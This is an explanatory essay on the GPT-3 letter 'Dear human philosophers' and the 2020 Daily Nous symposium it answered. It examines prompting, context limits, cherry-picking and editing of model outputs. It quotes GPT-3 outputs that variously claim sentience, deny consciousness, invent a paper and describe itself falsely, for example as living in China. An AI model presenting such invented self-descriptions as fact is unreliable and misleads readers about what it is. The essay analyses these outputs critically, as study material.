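# GPT-3's "Dear human philosophers" reply to its critics on Daily Nous (2020)

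## GPT-3 and the nine essays it was asked to answer

GPT-3 is a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. The AI company OpenAI first described it in May 2020. On 30 July 2020 the philosophy blog Daily Nous published short essays about it by nine philosophers. The philosopher Raphaël Millière then had GPT-3 write an answer to the essays, which begins "Dear human philosophers", and posted it on Twitter. Daily Nous later added an excerpt from the answer to its post, along with excerpts from three other GPT-3 replies.

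Whether the reply counts as an answer from GPT-3 depends partly on how the model produces text and partly on what the philosophers had claimed. Several had already argued that the model could not mean anything by what it wrote.

### How GPT-3 writes

GPT-3 works on tokens, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary that average about four characters of English. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). *Out of One, Many* (2022), a paper on using GPT-3 to simulate human survey samples, gives an example. A language model might make "home" likely and "bananas" unlikely after "Can you come", and the reverse after "Can you eat".

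The software then draws one token at random using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until the output reaches a set length or something else stops it. A token with a probability of 0.6 is drawn about six times in ten. Because each new token becomes part of the input for the next prediction, two runs that differ at the third word can produce very different texts.

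A prompt is the text a person gives the model, and an output is one continuation of that text. The same prompt can produce many outputs. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives an example. The prompt contained a poem by Cavafy and a poem by John Ashbery, followed by the title "Shadows on the Way" and the name Wallace Stevens. The model's four outputs were unrelated poems. One is about walking with grey and blue thoughts, another is about a small town where everyone knows everything, a third starts "The sun was all we had", and the fourth describes a road that leads nowhere. The researchers did not edit the poems or select among them, but they had tried a few prompts beforehand, and they cut each poem off where the model started a new title or drifted into prose.

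So GPT-3 can produce many different texts from the same prompt, and any one reply is only a sample of them.

The prompt strongly affects that spread. When Brown and colleagues gave the model only the first sentence of a news story, it often continued as if the sentence were a tweet and produced made-up replies. They fixed this by putting three complete news articles before the new headline. The model's parameters, the 175 billion numbers set during training, stayed the same.

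The nine essays could not have been in GPT-3's training data, so any specific information it had about them must have come from the prompt. The web crawl used in training covered 2016 to 2019, and the paper describing the finished model came out two months before the symposium. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, along with two collections of books and English Wikipedia. (The web crawl was 570 gigabytes after filtering; the figure of more than 45 terabytes that *Out of One, Many* gives for the training text is the crawl's size before filtering.)

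The nine essays were too long to fit in a GPT-3 prompt. GPT-3's context window, the most text it can take into account at once, is 2,048 tokens, which has to hold both the prompt and the output. At the average of 0.7 words per token that Brown and colleagues report, this is roughly 1,400 words. The essays run to about 50,000 characters, or some 12,000 tokens, around six times the limit. Whoever prompted GPT-3 could have shown it an extract or a summary, or just told it that some philosophers had written about it.

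GPT-3 also retains nothing between runs, so an essay pasted into one prompt doesn't affect the next output unless the person includes it in the new prompt.

GPT-3's output can still read well. Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines with their subtitles from a news site and had GPT-3 write an article of about 200 words for each. They then asked around 80 people in the United States to tell these from the human originals. The participants were right 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and the figure was the same for articles of about 500 words. But these were news stories, which can be plausible without maintaining a position as an argument must. Brown and colleagues also report that GPT-3's texts sometimes contradict or repeat themselves or include sentences that do not follow, and that they start to lose coherence over longer passages.

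### Who could use it in July 2020

Very few people could try GPT-3 themselves. On 11 June, OpenAI (2020) announced a private beta of a "text in, text out" service, in which a customer's software sends a prompt over the internet and gets a completion back. People had to request access. On 20 July, MIT Technology Review's article *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* reported that OpenAI had begun gradually releasing the model to selected applicants the week before. By the time OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft that September, it had received tens of thousands of applications, and its separate programme for academics was starting with what the company called a very limited number of researchers. The waiting list lasted until November 2021, when OpenAI (2021) let developers in supported countries sign up directly.

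Philosophers had to wait for access to GPT-3 like everyone else. Amanda Askell worked at OpenAI, and Henry Shevlin had used the model, but Cameron Buckner, a philosopher who writes about deep learning and who left a long comment under the essays, had to ask others to test his suggestion. "Only GPT-2 talks to me at the moment," he wrote, referring to the model's much smaller predecessor. Most readers of Daily Nous could see only the GPT-3 texts that other people had chosen to post, and couldn't rerun the prompts to see what else the model would produce.

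### The symposium

The essays appeared together as *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*. Annette Zimmermann, of the University of York and Harvard, guest-edited the collection and wrote one of the nine essays. The other eight were by Askell, David Chalmers (New York University), Justin Khoo (MIT), Carlos Montemayor (San Francisco State University), C. Thi Nguyen (University of Utah), Regina Rini (York University in Canada), Shevlin (University of Cambridge) and Shannon Vallor (University of Edinburgh).

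In her introduction, Zimmermann explains that the "Philosophers On" series publishes brief thoughts meant to start a discussion, not worked-out position papers, and she thanks the contributors for writing at very short notice. A successful objection to such a short essay may not apply to the view behind it, which is a reason to be cautious about saying that GPT-3 "refuted" the contributors.

Two of the essays have little bearing on whether GPT-3 could answer anyone. Zimmermann argues that the model reproduces the racial and gender bias in human-written text, and that people should ask what purpose any such tool serves and how it shifts power. Nguyen worries that institutions will train art-making systems on whatever is easy to measure, such as clicks and hours watched, and so miss most of what makes art valuable.

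Chalmers is the most generous to GPT-3. He thinks its abilities suggest "at least a weak form of intelligence", if intelligence is measured by behaviour. He is open to the idea that GPT-3 is conscious, because he is open to the same idea about a worm with 302 neurons, but he would expect any consciousness it had to be far simpler than a human's. When a commenter pressed him, he agreed that a system's parameter count is not a good reason to think it is conscious, and he put more weight on how richly structured its information processing is. He is undecided about whether GPT-3 understands anything, because it never connects its words to perception or action, and he suspects that the concept of understanding will need re-engineering.

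Chalmers is more cautious about agency, because GPT-3 does not seem to him to have goals or preferences beyond completing text. He compares it to "a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents", or perhaps an engine that could drive many of them, in which case those agents may be what we should assess for agency and consciousness. This complicates any attempt to get a reply from GPT-3 itself. If Chalmers is right, an "I" in the output belongs to whatever character the prompt produces, and a different prompt would produce a different one.

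Askell, who also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, makes the same point with an example that anyone with access could check. GPT-3, she writes, "lacks a coherent identity or belief state across contexts". If a prompt begins with "Hi, I'm Sarah and I like science", the output will be in Sarah's name and favorable to science, while a prompt from Bob, who thinks science is all nonsense, will produce output in Bob's name that is dismissive of it. She explains that many people wrote the training text, so the model has picked up the patterns of many speakers. Neither output should be taken as GPT-3's real opinion of science, and it is hard to see why its opinion of philosophers should be any different.

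She is also careful to say how she chose her own samples. She calls one "admittedly cherry-picked" and says whether others were the first or second output she got. Readers need that information to judge the samples because the outputs vary so much.

If GPT-3 has no settled point of view, it is unclear who is speaking when it produces a sentence, and Khoo and Rini give different answers. Khoo's essay is about free speech, and its main conclusion is that governments should regulate bots that flood public discussion. In reaching it, he argues that bots speak only in the sense that parrots do. He says they have no communicative intentions, meaning that they do not aim to share a thought or feeling with anybody, and that they do not know what ideas their words express. For this last claim he links to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese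 by following rules for shuffling symbols and understands none of it. A commenter objected that Khoo's claim could rest on a much weaker argument. Khoo replied that he accepts some version of Searle's argument but had not meant to suggest that it was the only one or even the best.

He also considers whether the speaker is the person who writes the prompt, with the bot as a megaphone. That fits a troll who uses a thousand bots to push one message. It fits less well when someone asks for a reply to nine essays without knowing what it will say, since a megaphone does not supply the words.

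Rini describes GPT-3 as neither a mind nor entirely a machine. She calls it a statistical abstraction of the contents of millions of minds, as expressed in their writing, so that "When GPT-3 speaks, it is only us speaking". Her account of where the material comes from agrees with what OpenAI has published about the training data. It doesn't explain why a particular output takes the line it does, which depends on the prompt and random sampling. Rini also anticipated something like the Millière reply. Her essay ends with the joke that if enough people write think pieces about the emptiness of machine-made opinion, GPT-4 "will surely have some convincing answers".

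Vallor makes the most demanding objection. She argues that understanding is a "lifelong social labor" by which people build and repair the connections of sense that tie them to others and to a shared world, so it cannot happen in an isolated performance, however clever. GPT-3 has no history in which to do this work and starts afresh each time. Her example is an essay GPT-3 wrote for Millière on whether AI can be conscious, which switches position every few sentences. She allows that something other than an animal mechanism could do this work in principle, but says that nothing in GPT-3 is built for it and predicts that the next, more powerful version will fail in the same way.

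She is right that GPT-3 keeps nothing between runs, but she overstates the point for a single output, where earlier sentences constrain later ones as long as they stay in the context window. Her main claim, however, does not depend on the quality of any one text. If understanding is a sustained project, even a flawless reply to the symposium would not show that GPT-3 had it, though a reply full of contradictions would be further evidence that it did not. Proving her wrong would require a model that held a position over time and defended it against objections.

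Montemayor also argues that human communication depends on joint attention, in which two or more people attend to the same thing in their surroundings and know that they do. He thinks systems like GPT-3 are still far from having the attention routines that genuine communication needs. He finds their output unnatural and potentially manipulative because the trust that grows out of joint attention is missing.

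Buckner objects to the impression he got from several of the essays that GPT-3 is a mindless heap of simple statistics. He says that GPT-3 was trained to predict the next word, but that to do this well it builds dozens of internal representations of every word in its input and uses a mechanism that engineers call "attention" to give more weight to the earlier words that matter most for the next one. If a user tells GPT-3 that they are sad about Bob, whom they talked to daily and played Frisbee with, and then corrects it by adding that Bob was their dog, Buckner expects the weight to move from the talking to the Frisbee. He leaves open whether this resembles the attention Montemayor had in mind, since nobody could yet interpret what goes on inside such models.

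Shevlin writes about how GPT-3 affects the people who use it. He had it produce a mock interview with the late novelist Terry Pratchett, and within minutes it was giving him lines like "Please help me. I'm scared." He knew that he was not dealing with a person, or with "a mind in any meaningful sense", but he still felt a twinge of obligation to comfort it. He expects people to develop lasting affection and sympathy for such systems, and thinks they may demand rights for them. He also warns that the dramatic samples people were sharing online were "subject to obvious selection effects", and that anyone who uses the model will soon run into non-sequiturs and glaring mistakes.

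## What the Millière reply says and how it was made

In a note above the four machine replies that it added to the essays by Zimmermann and colleagues, Daily Nous warned readers that the person prompting GPT-3 "usually did this a few times and picked the best reply to post". The note covers all four replies together, so it doesn't show whether Millière followed the usual practice or, if he did, how many outputs he looked at. It also doesn't define "best", which could have meant best argued or funniest.

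Daily Nous printed three sentences of Millière's reply and linked to the full text on Twitter. The excerpt begins and ends with an ellipsis, so someone at the blog must have picked it from inside the letter. Readers who didn't follow the link saw only this excerpt, taken from a text that Millière had probably already selected.

### The argument in the excerpt

According to the printed passage, philosophers often wrongly assume that "all intelligent behavior is a form of reasoning". This is an easy mistake because reasoning is "at the core of most intelligent behavior", but intelligent behavior "can arise through other mechanisms as well". The excerpt ends before naming any of these mechanisms, though the letter continues and may well name them later.

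The logic is simple and mostly fine. The philosophers supposedly believe that all intelligent behaviour is reasoning, and the answer is that some of it isn't. The concession that most of it has reasoning at its core doesn't contradict that answer.

Whether behaviour is reasoning is a separate question from what mechanism produces it. When someone works out a proof, the mechanism is a lot of neurons firing, and the person is reasoning even though no single neuron is. So intelligent behaviour could always come from a mechanism other than reasoning and still always be a form of reasoning. The objection therefore works only if "mechanisms" means something like "ways of getting to the right response", such as habit or trained skill, which is probably how most people would read it.

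Read that way, the claim is plausible, but philosophers had made it long before. Hubert Dreyfus's 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* is known for arguing that human skill mostly does not consist in following explicit rules, and that AI researchers went wrong by assuming it did. Dreyfus spent much of his career attacking this mistake, which the letter attributes to philosophers in general. Vallor recommends him in her essay as someone who at least took the hard problems of AI seriously.

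The concession about "most" behaviour also makes the argument harder to use in GPT-3's defence. If reasoning is at the core of most intelligent behaviour, then a system that cannot reason is probably not intelligent, unless there is a particular reason to count it as an exception. It also isn't obvious that GPT-3 cannot reason. Millière himself listed some common-sense reasoning and arithmetic among the model's abilities when he wrote about it that September. But Askell reports that it struggles with natural language inference, which involves identifying whether a text entails or contradicts a given statement. She adds that the model may just have trouble working out the task from a short prompt.

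That weakness matters because the reply is meant to rebut nine essays, which requires getting right what each of them rules out.

### Whom the charge fits

None of the nine contributors states the assumption that all intelligent behaviour is reasoning, and several of them reject something close to it.

Chalmers nearly makes the letter's point himself. He writes that GPT-3 suggests "a potential mindless path" to artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with human-like abilities across many domains. In his view, the training just analyzes the statistics of language, but doing this really well requires some capacities of general intelligence, and he thinks GPT-3 shows glimmers of them. One of his examples is a kind of puzzle he worked with as a graduate student: if abc goes to abd, what does iijjkk go to? A fellow student, Melanie Mitchell, spent years writing a program called Copycat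 to solve such puzzles. When she tried them on GPT-3, it did reasonably well, giving answers like iijjll, though not as well as Copycat. Chalmers finds this remarkable for a program that nobody had adapted to the puzzles, and he doesn't first ask whether GPT-3 reasoned its way to the answer.

Askell gave GPT-3 a task in Roish, a language she had made up, and its first output followed the rule she had in mind. She leaves open whether GPT-3 was generalising to something new or only combining patterns from its training text, and she has started to doubt that the two are easy to separate. If the letter's "other mechanisms" include combining patterns, Askell had already considered that explanation, with less certainty than the letter expresses.

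Montemayor isn't a good target either. He thinks that communication is founded on attention and that humans share this foundation with other animals. He also criticises "our anthropocentric aversion towards diverse intelligences", in which he includes artificial ones.

The passage is a stronger reply to Shevlin. He remarks that the thing he was talking to was not a mind in any meaningful sense, and soon afterwards writes that GPT-3's inner workings are "a world away" from those of intelligent agents like humans or animals. If intelligent behaviour can come about in several ways, unfamiliar workings are not enough to show that GPT-3 isn't intelligent. But Shevlin could accept that and keep his view, because he was talking about whether anyone was there to be frightened, and a system might behave intelligently with nobody there.

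Khoo could give a similar answer. The man in Searle's Chinese Room gives perfectly good replies in Chinese, and the thought experiment depends on his doing so. Searle accepts that the behaviour is intelligent but denies that the man understands Chinese, so an argument about where intelligent behaviour comes from doesn't address his claim.

Vallor is the contributor the letter most needed to answer, because she says outright that GPT-3 isn't intelligent. But she finds it lacking in understanding, which she doesn't equate with reasoning. In a longer version of her essay for the magazine Noema, she even says that "unthinking intelligence" will soon be everywhere, in the descendants of GPT-3. She calls this a reduced notion of intelligence that leaves out a core part of what humans share with other beings. So she can accept that intelligent behaviour arises in other ways and still ask what that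 kind of intelligence lacks. A real answer to her would have to argue either that intelligence doesn't need understanding or that GPT-3 has it, and the three sentences do neither.

They don't bear on the main arguments of Zimmermann, Nguyen or Rini, which are about justice, art and how widespread machine-generated text affects public discussion.

The charge fits a stock picture of what philosophers say about computers, which must be common in GPT-3's training text. It also fits the headline that Zimmermann quotes at the top of the symposium, in which GPT-3 is "completely mindless". Someone who had heard that some philosophers were sceptical about GPT-3, but had read none of their essays, could have written these three sentences. The passage Daily Nous chose therefore gives no sign that the prompt contained any of the essays, but it doesn't rule this out, since other parts of the letter may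 be more specific.

### What would fit in the prompt

The list of contents on the Daily Nous page labels the machine texts "Responses to this post by GPT-3", which suggests that GPT-3 was given the post. The essays are far too long for the whole post to fit in the 2,048-token context window, but part of it would fit. The table uses approximate word counts for the essays and the same average of 0.7 words per token as before. The last column gives the length of the longest letter GPT-3 could have produced with the whole prompt still in the context window.

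| Material in the prompt | Words | Tokens | Words left for the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-sentence instruction | 30 | 40 | 1,400 |
| Zimmermann's introduction | 600 | 860 | 830 |
| A 100-word summary of each essay | 900 | 1,290 | 530 |
| Chalmers's essay | 930 | 1,330 | 500 |
| Chalmers's and Vallor's essays | 1,600 | 2,290 | none |

Millière could have given GPT-3 one complete essay, but not Chalmers's and Vallor's together. To cover all nine contributors, he would have had to use summaries, and GPT-3 would then have been answering his or somebody else's reading of the essays.

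Zimmermann's introduction would have been convenient to paste in as a prompt. It names all the contributors and lists the questions they discuss, such as whether AI can be conscious and whether machines will ever understand, but it doesn't give any of their answers. GPT-3 could use a prompt like that to write a letter on the right topics, addressed to the right people, without any information about what they had argued.

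It is also unclear where the prompt ends and the letter begins. GPT-3 may have generated "Dear human philosophers", or Millière may have typed it, since writing the opening line is an easy way to get a letter from a model that continues text. If he typed it, GPT-3 was repeating a phrase from its prompt when it began the excerpt with "Human philosophers". Askell highlighted the words GPT-3 had added in one of her samples, but the Daily Nous excerpt has no such marking.

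Whoever wrote the salutation, somebody had to set up the situation in which a machine writes to its human critics. If the prompt had read "Professor Smith replies to the other contributors", the "I" of the reply would have been a different speaker, who wouldn't have referred to "human philosophers". The speaker in the excerpt sets itself apart from humans, as one would expect when a model continues a text whose supposed speaker is a computer.

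### Millière's account of an essay about GPT-3

On 9 September 2020, about six weeks after the symposium, Millière published *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* in the magazine Nautilus. The title borrows a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech meant to persuade without regard for truth. In a paragraph on the future of student essays, Millière mentions a philosophical essay about GPT-3 that he had the model write through an online service. He calls the essay "impressive" and says it took minimal effort, "involving some cherry-picking over several trials". Several colleagues told him that it could pass for the work of a first-year undergraduate and get a pretty decent grade.

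This essay may well be the letter to the philosophers. The letter is a philosophical text about GPT-3, Millière had posted it where his colleagues could see it, and the dates fit. But he doesn't name the essay or mention the symposium, and "essay" is a slightly odd word for something that begins "Dear human philosophers", so he could have been describing another text. If the two are the same, he has confirmed that he chose the letter from several attempts. Otherwise, the only evidence about selection is the Daily Nous note, which uses the word "usually", and the fact that he was choosing among outputs around this time.

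It is also unclear which service Millière used to access GPT-3. He calls OpenAI's criteria for granting access "rather opaque" and points out that people without access could get a sense of the model through open services built on it, such as the text adventure game AI Dungeon. He may have used AI Dungeon for the essay, although he doesn't say so. If he did, even he may not have known the full prompt, because a service of this kind can add its own text to what the user types.

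"Several trials" could also mean two different procedures. He may have run the same prompt a few times and kept the best complete essay, or he may have built the text in pieces, rerunning the model whenever a paragraph went wrong. In the second case, each paragraph he kept would have become part of the input for the next, so he would have steered the argument without writing any of it.

The reply may also have been edited. Millière mentions in the same paragraph that The Guardian had recently run an op-ed assembled from paragraphs of several GPT-3 outputs, and that the newspaper found this no different from editing a human op-ed. He doesn't say he did anything similar. Cherry-picking normally means choosing among outputs without changing them, but the term doesn't rule out small cuts.

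Millière gives much more detail about a smaller experiment at the end of his Nautilus article. He gave GPT-3 the first sentence of Frankfurt's book *On Bullshit*, which he had quoted at the start, and printed "one of the several outputs it came up with". It begins "Bullshitting is not always wrong, though sometimes it can be harmful." He remarks that the output "fittingly rings true", which suggests why he chose it. For the letter, neither Daily Nous nor the Nautilus article gives the exact prompt, the number of outputs or the extent of any editing. Without these details, readers can't tell how much of the letter's good sense is typical of GPT-3 and how much comes from Millière's selection or editing.

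### The philosophy paper of 25 July

Before the letter, Millière had already prompted GPT-3 to write a short philosophy paper, following a tongue-in-cheek suggestion by the philosopher Keith Frankish. He posted the paper on 25 July 2020, five days before the symposium. He thought it showed both the model's strengths and its weaknesses. He called its imitation of argument "uncanny, if very flawed", and found it often unintentionally funny. He was struck by how lyrical the conclusion became as it called for a revolution with the help of machines: "We will no longer be slaves to the system. We will be free."

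This is probably the essay on AI consciousness that Vallor criticises in the symposium. Millière must have made that essay before 30 July, when her piece came out. Her description in Noema, which mentions "laughable contradictions" among the essay's declarations of sincere and studied belief, also seems to fit this one. But she doesn't date the essay, and Millière could have produced two philosophy essays in the same week. Either way, she can't have meant the letter, which didn't exist yet.

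Besides faulting the essay's logic, she takes the ease with which GPT-3 wrote it as a sign that it didn't understand the question. A person who writes on AI consciousness has to work out a position that fits their other beliefs and that they can defend when people they know question it. GPT-3 did none of this. She compares it to a songbird mimicking a lullaby. The bird may sing much more tunefully than a new father singing his own version of his mother's lullaby, but it doesn't know what a lullaby is for, as he does.

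So the letter couldn't refute Vallor just by being coherent, though it could take away one of her examples. The excerpt is coherent, but it is only three sentences long, and Vallor was talking about reversals every few sentences. To check for those, a reader would need the whole letter, and preferably the outputs Millière threw away.

Millière's purpose may also have made a difference. He presented the July paper as a display of GPT-3's weaknesses as well as its strengths, so a few absurd reversals suited it. Anyone choosing a reply to nine professional philosophers would have a reason to discard such an output and run the prompt again. If the letter is more coherent than the paper, the cause could be a better prompt, luck or stricter selection, without any improvement in the model's philosophical ability over those few days.

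## The other GPT-3 replies and what selection does

The other three replies on Daily Nous, which appear in the update to the post by Zimmermann and colleagues, came from users of Hacker News, a technology forum where people were discussing the essays. The user minimaxir contributed the one whose speaker denies being conscious and is replying only "to defend my honor". Minimaxir also posted a file with the prompt and four outputs, so the outputs that nobody picked for that reply are public too.

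The prompt is a single sentence stating that GPT-3 has written a rebuttal to Hacker News comments arguing that GPT-3 is conscious. So this reply answers forum comments, not the nine essays, and the prompt didn't include the comments either. The prompt also set the side GPT-3 was supposed to take, since a rebuttal to those comments should deny that GPT-3 is conscious.

Two of the four outputs do. In the first, the speaker promises to respond to the comments ("I have some things to say") and then denies being conscious, a scientist or an academic. The last twelve lines alternate between "I am not intelligent, I am a neural network" and "I am not self-aware, I am a neural network". GPT-3 can easily fall into this kind of loop, because each repetition in the text makes another one more likely.

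Daily Nous printed only the first paragraph of the second output, and that paragraph is funny and well paced. In the second paragraph, the speaker takes being called conscious as an insult and repeats most of the denials. The third paragraph lists things the speaker can't do, such as write a poem or tell a joke, and breaks off after "I can't tell a lie. I can't tell the truth." By then this output too is falling into a loop, which readers of the excerpt couldn't have known.

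The other two outputs take the opposite side. In the third, the speaker uses "we" and is pleased to confirm that the commenters are right and that "we are sentient". The text then turns into a news report in which Facebook created GPT-3 and the model wrote its comments in a language called Lingua. In the fourth, the speaker is a crime-predicting AI that was trained on data from an American city and now lives in China. It insists that its feelings are genuine, including its jealousy of AIs that do a better job.

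The fourth output is also relevant to whether Millière typed the salutation in his letter himself. It begins "Dear humans, I read your articles with great interest", but minimaxir's prompt contains no salutation, so GPT-3 could evidently come up with that sort of opening by itself.

The same prompt produced two denials and two claims of sentience or real feelings. Whoever picked the funniest output also chose whether GPT-3 would appear to claim or deny being conscious. Four outputs are too few to show how often GPT-3 would have given each answer, and minimaxir may have run the prompt more times than the file shows.

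### The computer that read a paper

In the excerpt from dougmwne's reply, a computer reads a paper and realises that it "described my own thought process". The paper isn't the symposium, though readers could easily assume it is because Daily Nous printed the excerpt among the responses to the post.

A commenter under the essays linked to "GPT-3 on philosophers", which contains dougmwne's passage word for word, so it is the full text of that reply and not a fourth one. The user who saved this copy, sidedwards, told another user that they had no access to GPT-3 and had just found the response interesting. The copy doesn't include a prompt.

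The full text is a short story of about 1,400 words. In it, researchers at Google DeepMind build GPT-1 and GPT-2 (OpenAI made the real ones), find that the machine only parrots what it has read, and give up. A footnote in their paper leads the narrator to "Toward General Sentience", a paper by an unnamed MIT researcher. This is the paper in the excerpt, and GPT-3 made it up. It claims that all intelligent thinking depends on "concept blending" and that computers can't do this. One of its examples blends "plant" with "animal" to get "flower".

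The narrator is a computer, and it recognises its own thinking in a paper that says computers can't think that way. Either the paper is wrong about computers or the narrator is wrong about itself, and a human author might have built the story around that question. Instead, the narrator drops the subject and announces that it has solved the problem of free will, which the story hadn't mentioned before. Later it stops thinking in order to think, and blames its sluggish thoughts on hunger and lack of sleep. Vallor's complaint about an essay that keeps reversing its position fits this story much better than it fits the three sentences from Millière's letter.

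The story's length also limits what the prompt could have contained, because the story nearly fills the context window by itself. If GPT-3 wrote it in one run, there was room for a prompt of only a sentence or two, and not for any of the essays. If dougmwne generated it in stages, the first prompt could have been longer.

### Six accounts of one model

In the third Hacker News reply, from dwohnitmok, GPT-3 interviews itself. The "I" is an interviewer who has already interviewed GPT-3 several times and wants to know why it talks about philosophy. The interviewee has "a lot of answers" but isn't sure any are correct. Part of its best guess is that philosophy is easy to write about. GPT-3 wrote both parts, so an "I" in its output doesn't even have to refer to the character called GPT-3.

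The table sets out what the speakers in these texts claim about themselves.

| Text | What the speaker is | What it thinks or feels |
|---|---|---|
| minimaxir, first output | A neural network | Not conscious, intelligent or self-aware |
| minimaxir, second output (published) | A mathematical model that simulates human responses | No pain or enjoyment, but takes offence |
| minimaxir, third output | A "we" with creators to thank | Sentient |
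| minimaxir, fourth output | A crime-predicting AI living in China | Sadness, pride and jealousy, all genuine |
| dougmwne | A computer, apparently Google's | Despair, terror and hunger |
| dwohnitmok | GPT-3, giving an interview | Has been thinking about the question "a lot" |

These claims can't all be true of one model. Askell and Chalmers would expect the conflict, since they think GPT-3 takes on whatever character a prompt suggests. Some are also false. GPT-3 doesn't live in China, and it can't have been mulling over a question between interviews, because it keeps nothing from one run to the next.

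The denial in the published output may well be correct. But GPT-3 produced both the denial and the claims to sentience by continuing the same sentence, so a reader needs some other reason to believe it. A sceptic who quotes the denial as GPT-3 admitting that it isn't conscious makes the same mistake as a believer who quotes the third output.

### The answers Chalmers could endorse

Chalmers used GPT-3 in the comments and was open about how he did it. A reader called Hasen had asked him whether his openness to GPT-3 being conscious conflicted with one of his own arguments against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. The argument is that physical descriptions cover only structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged and how they change. One can deduce only more truths about structure and dynamics from such descriptions, and truths about consciousness are of a different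 kind. Hasen asked how GPT-3's parameters and processing could then show that it is conscious, and whether there was any other reason to think it is.

Chalmers replied that he had kept giving GPT-3 the questions "until it produced answers I could endorse", which took two or three attempts. He posted the answers with his own notes, marked with his initials.

GPT-3 answers the first question by saying that the argument is sound but leaves open whether GPT-3 is conscious. In its example, knowing that a man named Bob has a house and two cars tells us very little about his state of mind, but if someone has broken into the house, we can safely say that he has fears and concerns. In a note at this point, Chalmers calls this "the key point" and states it as the principle that structure can be evidence for consciousness without constituting it.

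That is a good answer to Hasen. The argument against physicalism rules out deducing consciousness from structure, but evidence can support a conclusion without entailing it. The answer is mostly Chalmers's, though. The principle is never stated in the Bob passage, and we can infer Bob's fears from the burglary only because we already assume that he is a person with a mind. Chalmers saw a view he could accept in a rather muddled example and then stated it properly.

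Chalmers also made the rest of the text partly his own assertion by the way he chose it. If an assistant drafted a letter and he kept sending it back until he agreed with it, people would hold him to what it said. Hasen treated the reply that way, thanking "Dave" and following up on something "you mention". Chalmers didn't fully endorse the text, since in his second note he accepts GPT-3's answer about parameters and then qualifies it.

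The answers are much weaker evidence of any view GPT-3 might have. If the first answer had been that GPT-3 was certainly conscious, Chalmers would presumably have run the question again, and Hasen would never have seen that answer. The published answers do show that GPT-3 could produce something acceptable to Chalmers within two or three attempts, which readers know only because he gave the number.

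### What the number of attempts changes

Suppose, for illustration, that one in five GPT-3 outputs is good enough to publish. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n outputs are bad is 0.8ⁿ, so the chance of getting at least one good output is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one good output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

Someone who generates ten replies will usually get at least one worth showing, even though the model fails four times out of five.

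This affects what a reader can infer from one good text. Suppose a second imaginary model writes something publishable four times in five. If each model gets one attempt, the better model is four times as likely to produce a good text, so seeing one is decent evidence of which model wrote it. If each gets ten attempts, the better model is almost certain to produce at least one good text and the worse model does so 89 per cent of the time, so seeing one is almost no evidence. When a reply is published without the number of attempts, the reader doesn't know which case applies.

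However, selecting from a thousand outputs can't produce a good reply if GPT-3 has no chance of writing one. A selected reply therefore shows that GPT-3 can write one that good, but not how often it does.

One remedy is to replace people's preferences with a fixed rule. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), researchers trained GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then asked the model and Dennett the same ten questions. They cut off each of the model's answers at the first full stop after it reached about the length of Dennett's own.

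### Joining pieces together

On 8 September 2020 The Guardian ran a GPT-3 op-ed headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020) reports that Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, generated eight articles, and the commissioning editor, Amana Fontanella-Khan, combined the parts she found most thought-provoking. The prompt asked for about 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI and supplied an introduction that included the line "Artificial Intelligence will not destroy humans. Believe me." An article from RMIT, a university in Melbourne, quotes the editors as saying they also cut some lines and paragraphs and reordered others.

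Combining paragraphs from different outputs goes much further than choosing one output. The editor creates the connections between the combined paragraphs, whereas the model is responsible for any coherence in the argument of a whole output.

Joining paragraphs from different outputs also improves the odds of getting a good article. Suppose an article has eight paragraphs, each with an even chance of being good. The chance that all eight are good in a single output is 1 in 256. With eight outputs, there is about a 3 per cent chance that at least one is good all the way through. An editor who can take each paragraph from any of the eight outputs has about a 97 per cent chance of finding a good version of every paragraph. This calculation ignores whether the paragraphs fit together, which the editor has to fix.

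The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) objected that the newspaper had not published the eight originals or its edits, so nobody could judge how much of the result was GPT-3's. The Guardian had said the piece took less time to edit than many human op-eds, and The Next Web suggested that this could be largely because of the detailed introduction. It also quoted the science writer Martin Robbins, who compared the method to pasting together lines from spam e-mails and "claiming the spammers composed Hamlet".

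Robbins is being unfair, because the outputs were on topic and probably needed much less editing than spam would. But the complaint about the missing originals is right. Fontanella-Khan told Tobitt that publishing all eight "would have seemed like just too much". That is a reason not to print them all in the newspaper, but the editors could still have put them online.

She had wanted to show GPT-3's range, since it was cheeky in some places and earnest in others. In the finished op-ed, that range looks like one robot's changing moods. The eight originals might instead have given readers the impression that there was no single robot with a view about humans.

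### Don't human writers discard drafts?

Fontanella-Khan defended the editing by saying, "It's what we do with human writers." The same defence works for picking one output from several, since philosophers also throw away bad drafts and nobody accuses them of cherry-picking.

The comparison is fair as far as the quality of the text goes, since discarded drafts don't make a good essay worse. But it also matters who judges the drafts, and by what standard. A philosopher usually discards a draft because she has decided that it is wrong or isn't what she meant. She remembers the problem and tries to fix it in the next draft. GPT-3 had no part in rejecting any of these outputs, and it keeps no trace of failed attempts, so its tenth output is no more considered than its first.

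The people selecting the text also set the standard for it. Chalmers kept what he could endorse, and Fontanella-Khan kept what she found thought-provoking. Millière argues in Nautilus that GPT-3 has no intrinsic concern for truth or falsity and lacks the intentions and beliefs that drive human language use. If he is right, GPT-3 wasn't trying to say anything, so its drafts couldn't be judged by whether they said what it meant.

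If an opinion editor reads eight submissions and prints the liveliest, the article still belongs to its writer, even if the writers would have judged by another standard. Each of them thought their piece was worth sending and would presumably stand by it. A closer human parallel to minimaxir's file would be one contributor who sent in four articles, two saying that he was conscious and two saying that he wasn't, and let the editor pick. The editor could print a very good article that way, but readers would be wrong to take it as the contributor's opinion.

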